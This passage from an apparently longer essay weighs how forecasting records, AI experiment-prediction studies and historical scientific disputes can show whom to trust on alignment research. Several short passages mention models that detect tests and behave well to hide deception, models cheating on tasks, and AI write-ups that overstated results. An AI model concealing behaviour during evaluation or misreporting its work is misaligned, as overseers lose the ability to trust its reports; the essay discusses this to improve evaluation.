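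AI systems have now caught up with skilled human forecasters on questions of this kind. A July 2026 analysis could not statistically distinguish the best AI forecasting agents from skilled humans (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

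### Who was right about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was designed to test whether short-term accuracy could show whom to believe about humanity's long-term future. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

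Events have since settled 38 of the shorter-term questions. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what actually happened on four questions about AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
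| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' lead on these questions did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than a rule that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

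The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks. But with only 38 questions, luck strongly affected each person's score and could have hidden a weak correlation.

The AI questions alone are limited evidence that the more worried group, the experts, was right. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios in the table would favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four partly reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than expected. If they amount to little more than one question, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1. Even 65 to 1 would mainly support the experts' expectation of rapid progress, which someone can share while still thinking that people will keep the resulting systems under control.

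Two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, also bet on the Olympiad. Yudkowsky expects AI to make a sudden and probably disastrous jump in ability, while Christiano expects more gradual change. Christiano gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). In July 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had achieved a gold-level result under the same rules as human contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). A prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

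Yudkowsky won, although he had also thought the result unlikely. He had given it twice the probability Christiano had, so the win doubles the odds in favor of whatever led him to his forecast. An observer who started undecided between the two would need four or five independent wins of this size to become 95 percent sure. If AI had not won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1.

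Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would change some of his long-term views. For example, he expected to raise his probability of a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 30 to 50 percent. But he called the wager mostly a test of his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. When the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

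The writer Benjamin Todd made a broader comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), scoring 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium problem in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment yet.

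Todd traces many of his errors to one judgment. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Anyone who had bet on the faster trend would have done well on many questions. A long list of correct predictions may therefore show only that a person was right about one thing.

These forecasts did separate people who expected rapid progress from people who didn't, but they are much weaker evidence of who is right on safety. *AI 2027*, a scenario by writers who warn that AI could end in catastrophe, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. The leaders of AI companies, who mostly think they can manage the danger, also did well. An outsider who chose advisers by their scores would end up with people who hold each view.

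### When rival theories predict the same thing

Suppose one researcher believes that current methods of training models to be honest will keep working as models improve. Another believes they will fail once a model can tell when people are testing it and hide what it is doing. Both think next year's models have a 90 percent chance of passing the standard honesty tests. If the models pass, the result favors neither theory, because both researchers thought it equally likely. A hundred more questions of the same kind would leave the odds between the theories unchanged, even if both researchers had excellent Brier scores. The theories differ only about more capable systems, and by the time those exist it may be too late to use the answer.

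A wrong theory can also forecast well for a long time. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly accurately for centuries, even though it wrongly assumed that they circle the earth.

The other part of the objection is that forecasting progress on a problem and solving it are different skills. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists on questions in the specialists' own fields, but that doesn't mean they could design a vaccine. The rule that predicted no change uses no knowledge of any field, yet it beat individuals in both groups. Conversely, an excellent engineer may be poor at predicting what the rest of the industry will achieve by next December.

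Research advice is also usually conditional. A researcher claims, for example, that training a model in a certain way will make it safer. Skill at ordinary forecasts may not extend to conditional ones. According to Alexander, about a year ago researchers tested AI forecasters on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts about causes. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with an election.

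### Searching for questions that divide them

Defenders of forecasting records can reply that researchers should look for questions on which their theories disagree, because a few good ones would be far more informative than hundreds of ordinary ones. If one theory gives an event a 60 percent chance and its rival gives it 40 percent, the odds in favor of the first theory rise by a factor of 1.5 if the event happens and fall by the same factor if it doesn't. If the first theory is right, about 37 independent questions of this kind would typically be enough to favor it by 20 to 1. With probabilities of 55 and 45 percent, it would take about 150.

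Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such questions with little success. Christiano thought that many questions bore on their deeper disagreement, but they could not find one they would answer differently. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case winning would be no use to him. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

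The most systematic attempt was *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a project by the institute behind the persuasion tournament. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half skeptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither side moved much toward the other during the project. Participants expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

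That result is discouraging, but it concerns the chance of catastrophe over most of a century, which depends on politics and luck as well as on how AI systems work. Narrower technical disputes may be easier to turn into forecasts. Two schools could predict, for instance, whether a method that makes one generation of models more honest will still work on the next, or whether models trained on one kind of task will start to cheat on another. Forecasts about experiments also test more directly the skill that an outsider wants to measure, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result probably understands something about the system.

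### AI systems that predict experiments

A human researcher might have a few dozen such predictions tested over a career. An AI system can make hundreds in a day, so it could quickly build a large enough record if there were enough experiments to score its predictions against.

The early comparisons with human experts came from other sciences. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), models were right 81 percent of the time and neuroscientists 63 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts of effect sizes correlated at 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.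 *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports a correlation of 0.85 across 70 survey experiments, matching or beating human forecasters.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared specialists with an AI system at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, such as which of two methods would more often get past a model's safeguards. The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to search older papers. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Groups of five specialists, voting on each pair, were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance. Even the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the results were known, reached only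 60 percent.

The lead over the specialists amounts to seven pairs out of 45. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. It scored 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas that it could not have read about, which suggests that it had not just memorized results. The skill came from the training, since leading models of the time did no better than chance without it. (Whether training on predictable results could produce a wider skill is a separate question.)

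Experts may be better than AI models at knowing when to trust their own predictions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) drew 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14 to 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. But the experts were right about 80 percent of the time when they said an outcome was easy to predict without running the experiment, and about 5 percent when they said it was hard. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however predictable they thought the outcome was. A laboratory could therefore have acted on the experts' most confident predictions, but could not have used the models' ratings to decide which of their predictions to trust. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own predictions better.

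The newest figures cover current models but lack human scores for comparison. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, such as averaging the predictions of two models instead of using one. Other runs of the models then predicted the score after each change. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). The researchers estimate that a developer who tried only the change Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 percent of the gain from the best one.

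All five models in the study underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied greatly from one task to another. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Both tasks were ordinary machine learning problems with a clear numerical score, so a good record on one kind of experiment is weak evidence of accuracy even on similar ones. Bansal and colleagues also found that the models' forecasts were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for others', which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use models to assess research.

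*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from AI research projects. It compared them with a simple rule that each experiment would repeat the project's previous score. The best models closed about half the gap between the rule's error and the smallest error possible given the random variation between repeated runs. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

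The same study did compare models with people on a closely related skill, choosing which experiments to run. Twenty-four human experts and 20 models worked on research problems with the same limited computing time, and a separate AI system wrote all the code so that programming ability didn't affect the result. On average, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time to match the best human attempt, though the plausible range runs from slightly less time to less than a quarter of it. It cost about one-thirtieth as much per attempt.

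People were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This weakness matters more for alignment than for the problems in the study, which Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made quick and easy to score. When a score is only a rough substitute for what researchers care about, a model may predict it accurately and still be wrong about what it means.

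## Whether success in checkable fields carries over to uncheckable ones

People can check many skills, including predicting the results of experiments, and current AI systems are excellent at several of them. Excellent work where people can check it is evidence that a person or system will also do good work where nobody can, but only to the extent that the two skills are correlated.

### The arithmetic of transfer

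Suppose researchers could measure skill at mathematics and skill at judging alignment proposals in a large group of people, and found a correlation of 0.3. About one person in 740 is three standard deviations above average at mathematics. If both skills follow a normal distribution, that person's expected score at judging proposals is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 standard deviations above average. Individual scores vary around this figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954, so the person has about a 12 percent chance of being more than two standard deviations above average at judging proposals.

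| Correlation between the skills | Expected score in the second skill | Chance of exceeding 2 | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 95% | Under 0.1% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the brilliant mathematician is about five times as likely as a random person to be outstanding at the second skill, but probably isn't. A modest result on a closely related test can raise the expected score just as much. If a test correlates at 0.9 with the second skill, someone only one standard deviation above average on that test also has an expected score 0.9 standard deviations above average on the skill.

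To calculate the correlation between skill in a checkable field and skill in an uncheckable one, researchers have to score the same people on both. If nobody can grade the second skill, researchers can only use other people's opinions of the work, so a study of mathematicians, for example, would show how well mathematicians please those judges.

Even a correlation measured correctly in people might not hold for AI systems. When people are good at several subjects, the cause is often a general trait, such as learning quickly or working carefully. By contrast, training a model on an enormous number of problems with automatically checked answers may improve its mathematics without improving much else. On the other hand, a model has read far more widely than any mathematician, so its knowledge might carry over better than a person's. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike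 human ones. For example, an agent might design a sophisticated test for hidden aims and then give the file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A person able to design the test would be unlikely to do that.

Comparing many AI models also would not show whether training a particular model in mathematics makes it a better judge of alignment research. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two skills will rise together across generations, as height and vocabulary do among children of different ages.

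### Experts outside their own fields

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. When medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it didn't have these effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgment outside their own field. Ballantyne thinks that experts need both a field's evidence and the skills to interpret it, and that trespassers lack at least one.

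Experts who make judgments outside their field might reply that their skills transfer. Psychologists have found that skills can transfer between similar tasks but often fail to transfer between tasks that look different. In an experiment repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure.

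People may also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One explained that he only had to add the numbers. An expert who is used to well-defined problems might similarly replace a disputed question with one they know how to solve.

Ballantyne advises asking for a track record in the new field, just as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some. That is sensible in medicine, where trials could show that Pauling was wrong. But in a field without agreed standards, people may disagree about whether the track record is any good.

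Past success can mislead even when experts stay in their own field. The scientists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis, the latter a Nobel laureate in chemistry, influenced Thabo Mbeki's decision to withhold HIV drugs from pregnant women. Collins and Evans attribute the two scientists' bad advice to outdated expertise. But such cases do not show how often eminent scientists go wrong, because people remember the spectacular failures. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger apologized for writing about biology in his 1944 book, yet it helped inspire the discoverers of DNA's structure.

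Some experience carries over. Collins and Evans use the term *referred expertise* for expertise from one field that a person applies indirectly in another. The notes in *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* give the example of a physicist running a telescope project. Someone who has done difficult experiments may know how technical disagreements develop and when a schedule is unrealistic, without having built a telescope. Telescope specialists still supply the detailed knowledge, and everyone can eventually see whether the telescope works. An AI system with a strong record in software might likewise be good at organizing an alignment project while other people judged its conclusions.

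Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that relevant skills give trespassers a defense more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously.

### Moral experts and the missing check

In ethics, it is unclear what a good record would look like. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that people are in no position to identify moral experts, because there is no independent check, free of serious controversy, on who gets moral questions right. Outsiders can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but they can compare a moral adviser's judgments only with other moral opinions. Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that McGrath accepts that some people may be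 much better than others at answering moral questions, but claims that nobody, not even an expert, can tell who they are.

Studying a question for a long time doesn't provide a way to check the answer. Philosophers have examined moral questions thoroughly without reaching agreement, and people also disagree about what good moral training is. McGrath points out that it might consist of ethics courses, or of growing up among virtuous people who rarely examine arguments. Cholbi similarly argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is correct. Alignment researchers also disagree about how much weight to give experience with current models.

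McGrath later accepted an important exception. Opponents of slavery had good reason to think their moral judgment was better than that of its defenders, many of whom had money at stake. Sherman notes that no independent check shows that financial interests distort moral judgment. People infer this from how such interests distort judgments that can be checked.

This is itself a convincing inference from checkable fields to an uncheckable one. Faults probably carry over more reliably than strengths. Skill at algebra helps only with problems that involve algebra, while a habit of ignoring unwelcome evidence can spoil almost any judgment. Sherman suggests other faults that count against someone on a disputed question, such as refusing to consider that one might be wrong. To avoid begging the question, he counts a fault only if most people who have considered the matter recognize it as one, the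 accused person probably would too on reflection, and there is a plausible explanation of why that person hasn't noticed it.

Sherman thinks screening out people with such faults can show which side most of the better-placed judges favor. That works if the faults are concentrated on one side. In alignment, careful and open-minded researchers disagree, so screening could improve both sides without showing which is right.

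Another reply addresses a puzzle McGrath raised in 2011. If moral questions have true answers, relying on a moral expert should seem as normal as believing a geographer who says that Tartu is in Estonia. Yet it seems odd to believe that eating meat is permissible only because someone else said so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that this seems odd because people see it as deferring to an equal, which looks suspicious in any subject. This may explain why people hesitate to rely on moral experts, but it gives them no way to identify one.

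The same paper describes a kind of deference that seems reasonable. Someone who has already decided to give to the charity that saves the most lives per dollar can ask a friend in the nonprofit sector which charity that is. An outsider can treat a question about alignment the same way, by trusting a proven programmer or AI system on the parts their track record covers and asking who answered the rest.

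### Proofs and open-ended research

According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions about the minimum time needed to solve certain basic computing problems. Vassilevska Williams said in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. AI can therefore show that specialists were wrong, at least when it can give them a proof.

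AI's results in open-ended research have been much weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure when they repeated the test with a second model and different supporting software. Two questions are a small sample, and the judges might have preferred their own approach to each, but they had thought about the questions in detail and were well placed to notice mistakes.

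Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. By Sherman's reasoning, readers should therefore be more cautious about the models' work on questions where nobody could measure the gain.

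But Epoch's task was checkable, since the models could measure whether a method worked. The company Prime Intellect ran a similar test, in which agents tried to improve a measurable result without internet access. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. So difficulty of checking can't fully explain AI's weakness in open-ended research. Mathematicians had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly, whereas a researcher often has to decide what the problem is. An AI system might learn to choose better problems and still be unreliable when nobody can grade its answers, or it might become reliable in those cases and still choose problems poorly.

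Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study of the quality of AI systems' ideas, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had language models generate hypotheses from puzzles in scientists' own papers, and invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate the hypotheses. Of those invited, 6,749 took part. Every model predicted the absence of an expected effect far less often than human researchers did. This is a serious weakness, because a scientist who never predicts a negative result will miss many true answers.

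The hypotheses scored lowest in the social sciences, which Bao and colleagues think reflects weaker performance in fields with many competing approaches. That would be bad news for alignment, but scientists in a divided field may also rate any idea from outside their own school poorly. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses however highly they rated them, so the ratings and choices did not measure quality alone. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' preferences. It predicted those preferences up to 27 percent better than leading models did, and matched them more closely than reviewers matched one another. This shows that a model can learn scientific taste, but not that the hypotheses scientists prefer are true.

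### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between the mathematical proofs and the rejected papers fits this description. One reason to expect the gap to widen is that developers can train models much more easily on tasks that a computer can grade.

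Other evidence suggests that harder-to-grade skills are improving too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as checkable ones. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a current model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, which is evidence that AI is good at more than carrying out instructions.

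In another recent test, agents had to work out how heat moved through a sample of unknown material. They could use a simulator, but it sometimes left out real physics, and they were not told when it did. At their default settings, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably with the missing physics. Noticing that a tool rests on a false assumption is closer to what alignment research requires than solving a fully specified problem. However, the people running the test could grade the answers because they knew what was wrong with the simulator.

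A gap can also widen while performance improves on both kinds of task. Showing that it is widening would require comparable measurements of both over time. METR measures progress on checkable tasks by the length of task that models complete half the time, which now reaches 27 hours. There is no similarly clear scale for how well models choose which alignment problem to work on. The evidence supports a large gap between AI's best mathematics and its open-ended research, but it doesn't show that open-ended research has stopped improving, or reliably show how fast the gap is changing.

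### True tasks and training proxies

Developers who want an AI system to do work they can't grade may train it on related work they can grade. Bowkis and colleagues call the work developers want the *true task* and the easier substitute a *training proxy*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

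Practice at predicting the results of honesty tests may help, because a system that does this well may have learned what makes models honest. But it may have learned only what makes them pass. Suppose one system understands when a model will deceive people, and another has learned which kinds of model recognize a test and behave well during it. If the existing tests can't expose that behavior, both systems could predict 90 percent of the results correctly, even though only the first could design a better test.

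The main difficulty is that nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to the true task if they can't grade that task. In the regression example, the researcher would have every score for the first skill but none for the second. Adding thousands of proxy tasks would only make the first set of scores more precise.

Some people expect that training models on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will give them good judgment elsewhere, and cite how well models already write. Bowkis and colleagues don't think writing is a good example. It has no exact standard, but people can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train models on human judgments of it. Success at writing is therefore little evidence of how models will do on tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

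They suggest two ways forward. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalizes to predict transfer without grading the true task. Or they could find better ways to grade the true task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge. The first approach requires a theory that nobody yet has, and in the second some of the parts may still be matters on which experts disagree. (The Institute's wider argument concerns what happens when developers rely on such work to decide that a system is safe.)

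### Experiments that hide the answers

Researchers can't measure transfer to tasks that no one can grade, but they can measure it on tasks that only seem ungradable to the participants. Bowkis and colleagues propose using problems that specialists can judge but other people can't. Non-specialists would supervise an AI system with whatever methods they liked, and specialists would then grade the system's work. If the non-specialists had confidently approved bad work, their methods would be unsafe to use on problems that have no specialists.

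Another proposal uses research that people finished after a model's training data ended. An experimenter could give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the first half of a project and compare its next steps with those of the human team. The same material could test whether checkable tasks are good training proxies for research judgment. Suppose training on checkable tasks raises a model's score on those tasks from 50 to 80 percent, and its score on the hidden research judgments from 40 to 46 percent. The gain on the judgments is a fifth of the gain on the checkable tasks. A control model that received different training would help show whether the checkable tasks caused the improvement in judgment.

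Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was a small version of this idea, since the answers were unpublished and the agents could not look them up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the project's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. This is a useful precaution, because people can easily say after seeing a failure that they expected it.

Hidden answers don't stay hidden for long. The two newer models that Epoch AI tried on its task already had information about the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task, and it was impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from ability rather than memory. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier training data, so that more recent discoveries can still serve as hidden answers. But those models may not transfer skills in the same way as the systems that developers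 want to trust.

A larger problem is that every hidden answer comes from a question that somebody managed to settle. The open questions in alignment may have stayed open because they differ from the settled ones. Experimenters could partly address this by testing transfer to tasks that are progressively harder to settle, from those any programmer can grade to those on which specialists agreed only after years of argument. If the share of the gain that carried over fell from 60 percent to 40 and then to 20, they would have little reason to expect much transfer to questions nobody has settled. If it stayed near 60 percent, they would have more reason for optimism, but applying the result to unsettled questions would still be an extrapolation.

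## How disputed experts fared in young sciences

Past scientific disputes are another set of problems whose answers were unknown at the time. Some of the disputed researchers turned out to be right and others wrong, so their cases can show which cues would have helped an outsider choose between them.

### Handwashing in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives in the second. In 1846, childbed fever killed 11.4 percent of mothers in the first clinic and 2.8 percent in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant doctor in the first clinic, found a likely explanation when a colleague died from a cut received during an autopsy. The colleague's body showed the same changes as the mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and in 1847 he made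 them wash them in a chlorine solution. In 1848, the first full year of washing, the death rate was 1.3 percent in both clinics.

Credentials favored Semmelweis's opponents. Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the clinic, attributed the improvement to natural variation. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, agreed and added that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill anyone. Charles Meigs, an influential American obstetrician who rejected contagion, asked why it would be deadly to new mothers and harmless to everyone else, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. Endorsements were more divided, because several of Vienna's leading medical professors supported Semmelweis.

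Semmelweis's critics had better grounds than people usually remember. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, point out that a supporter published figures for only the last seven months of 1847, when 3.04 percent of mothers died. The rate for the previous five months appeared to be 5.6 percent but was probably 7.8 percent, because someone seems to have recorded 312 births as 912. The clinic's death rate had also been 3.0 percent in 1838, when nobody washed in chlorine. The results for 1848 were much harder to explain away, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861.

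The 1847 figures were disappointing partly because doctors had examined a woman with an infected cancer and then examined other women without washing again. Semmelweis extended his theory to include decaying matter from living patients and made the staff wash between examinations. He was still wrong about the mechanism, since living bacteria cause the disease, and he insisted that his explanation covered every case. He left most criticism unanswered for 13 years, hoping time would prove him right, then published a long book attacking his critics.

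Germ theory eventually settled the dispute. Louis Pasteur identified bacteria in patients with childbed fever in 1879, 32 years after Semmelweis introduced handwashing. Surgeons had accepted Joseph Lister's antiseptic methods much faster than doctors accepted handwashing. Lynøe and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Lister disinfected the air above a wound, a method that fitted the common belief that bad air caused disease and didn't imply that surgeons' hands were at fault.

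Many clinics adopted chlorine washing long before their doctors accepted the theory behind it. A hospital administrator could compare deaths in two clinics without knowing how the disease spread. The comparison was more informative because the hospital assigned women to the clinics mainly by the day they arrived. Outsiders can sometimes judge a remedy this way even when they can't judge the expert's explanation.

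### Moving continents

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once been joined and later drifted apart. He showed that rock formations in South Africa matched some in South America, that the same fossils appeared on opposite sides of oceans, and that glaciers had once covered places now far too warm for them. Most geologists explained the fossils with land bridges that had later disappeared.

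Wegener also made serious mistakes. He thought the continents plowed through the ocean floor, driven by tidal forces and the earth's spin. He cited measurements that showed Greenland moving away from Europe by ten meters a year, but continents move only a few centimeters a year. According to *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013), the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained in 1924 that the theory explained nothing geophysicists wanted to explain. Many geologists also resented criticism from a meteorologist. Wegener admitted that the forces he had proposed were inadequate, and wrote in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*).

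Oreskes argues in *Continental Drift* that American geologists opposed drift because of existing commitments, including ideas about how to do science. They thought that good researchers gathered observations and weighed several hypotheses, while Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and looked for support. Oreskes rejects the usual explanation, that nobody could say what moved the continents. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that heat from radioactive elements caused slow currents in the earth's mantle, which carried the continents along. Many geologists read his work and thought he had found the cause, but American opposition continued. If Oreskes is right, even a standard that most of a field's members share can lead them to reject a correct idea.

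The physicist James Trefil is more sympathetic to the critics. He stresses that the theory geologists eventually accepted was not Wegener's, because it left out several of his false claims and supplied a proper mechanism. Both accounts can be partly right, since the critics had good reasons to reject Wegener's mechanism but weaker ones to reject the idea that continents move.

An outsider might have judged the dispute over continental drift better by asking which geologists had seen the relevant rocks. *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the strongest supporters of drift tended to be the few scientists who had worked on several continents. One of them, the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, traveled to South America and compared its rocks with those at home.

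The decisive evidence came from the ocean floor. Surveys in the 1950s had found stripes of rock there, each magnetized in the opposite direction to its neighbors. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed an explanation. Molten rock rises at underwater ridges, records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it hardens, and spreads outward, so a new stripe begins each time the field reverses. Scientists had confirmed this by 1966, and almost all geologists accepted moving plates by 1970, 58 years after Wegener's first article on continental drift and 40 years after his death.

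### Bacteria and ulcers

In the early 1980s, pathologist Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, a young physician, argued in Perth, Australia, that a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach inflammation and ulcers. Most specialists blamed excess acid and thought nothing could live in the stomach. *The Lancet* published two letters from Warren and Marshall in 1983, but the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected a summary of their 100-patient study for its annual conference, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

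A reasonable objection was that the bacteria might settle in stomachs that were already damaged. Marshall answered it in 1984 by drinking a culture of them, and he became ill within days. Scientific American's *When Scientists Experiment on Themselves* explains that he showed the bacteria can cause acute gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. People often mistake his illness for an ulcer. Evidence that the bacteria also cause ulcers came later, from clinical trials in which ulcers came back much less often in patients whose infection antibiotics had cured. In February 1994, 11 years after the letters, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

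Marshall was not always persuasive. A former skeptic told Good Morning America that he "came across as a zealot". The bacterium only partly explains ulcers, since most infected people never develop one, and drugs such as aspirin can cause ulcers without it. Even so, the dispute was short, partly because doctors could test the treatment on ordinary patients and see within a year or two whether it worked.

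### Neural networks after 1969

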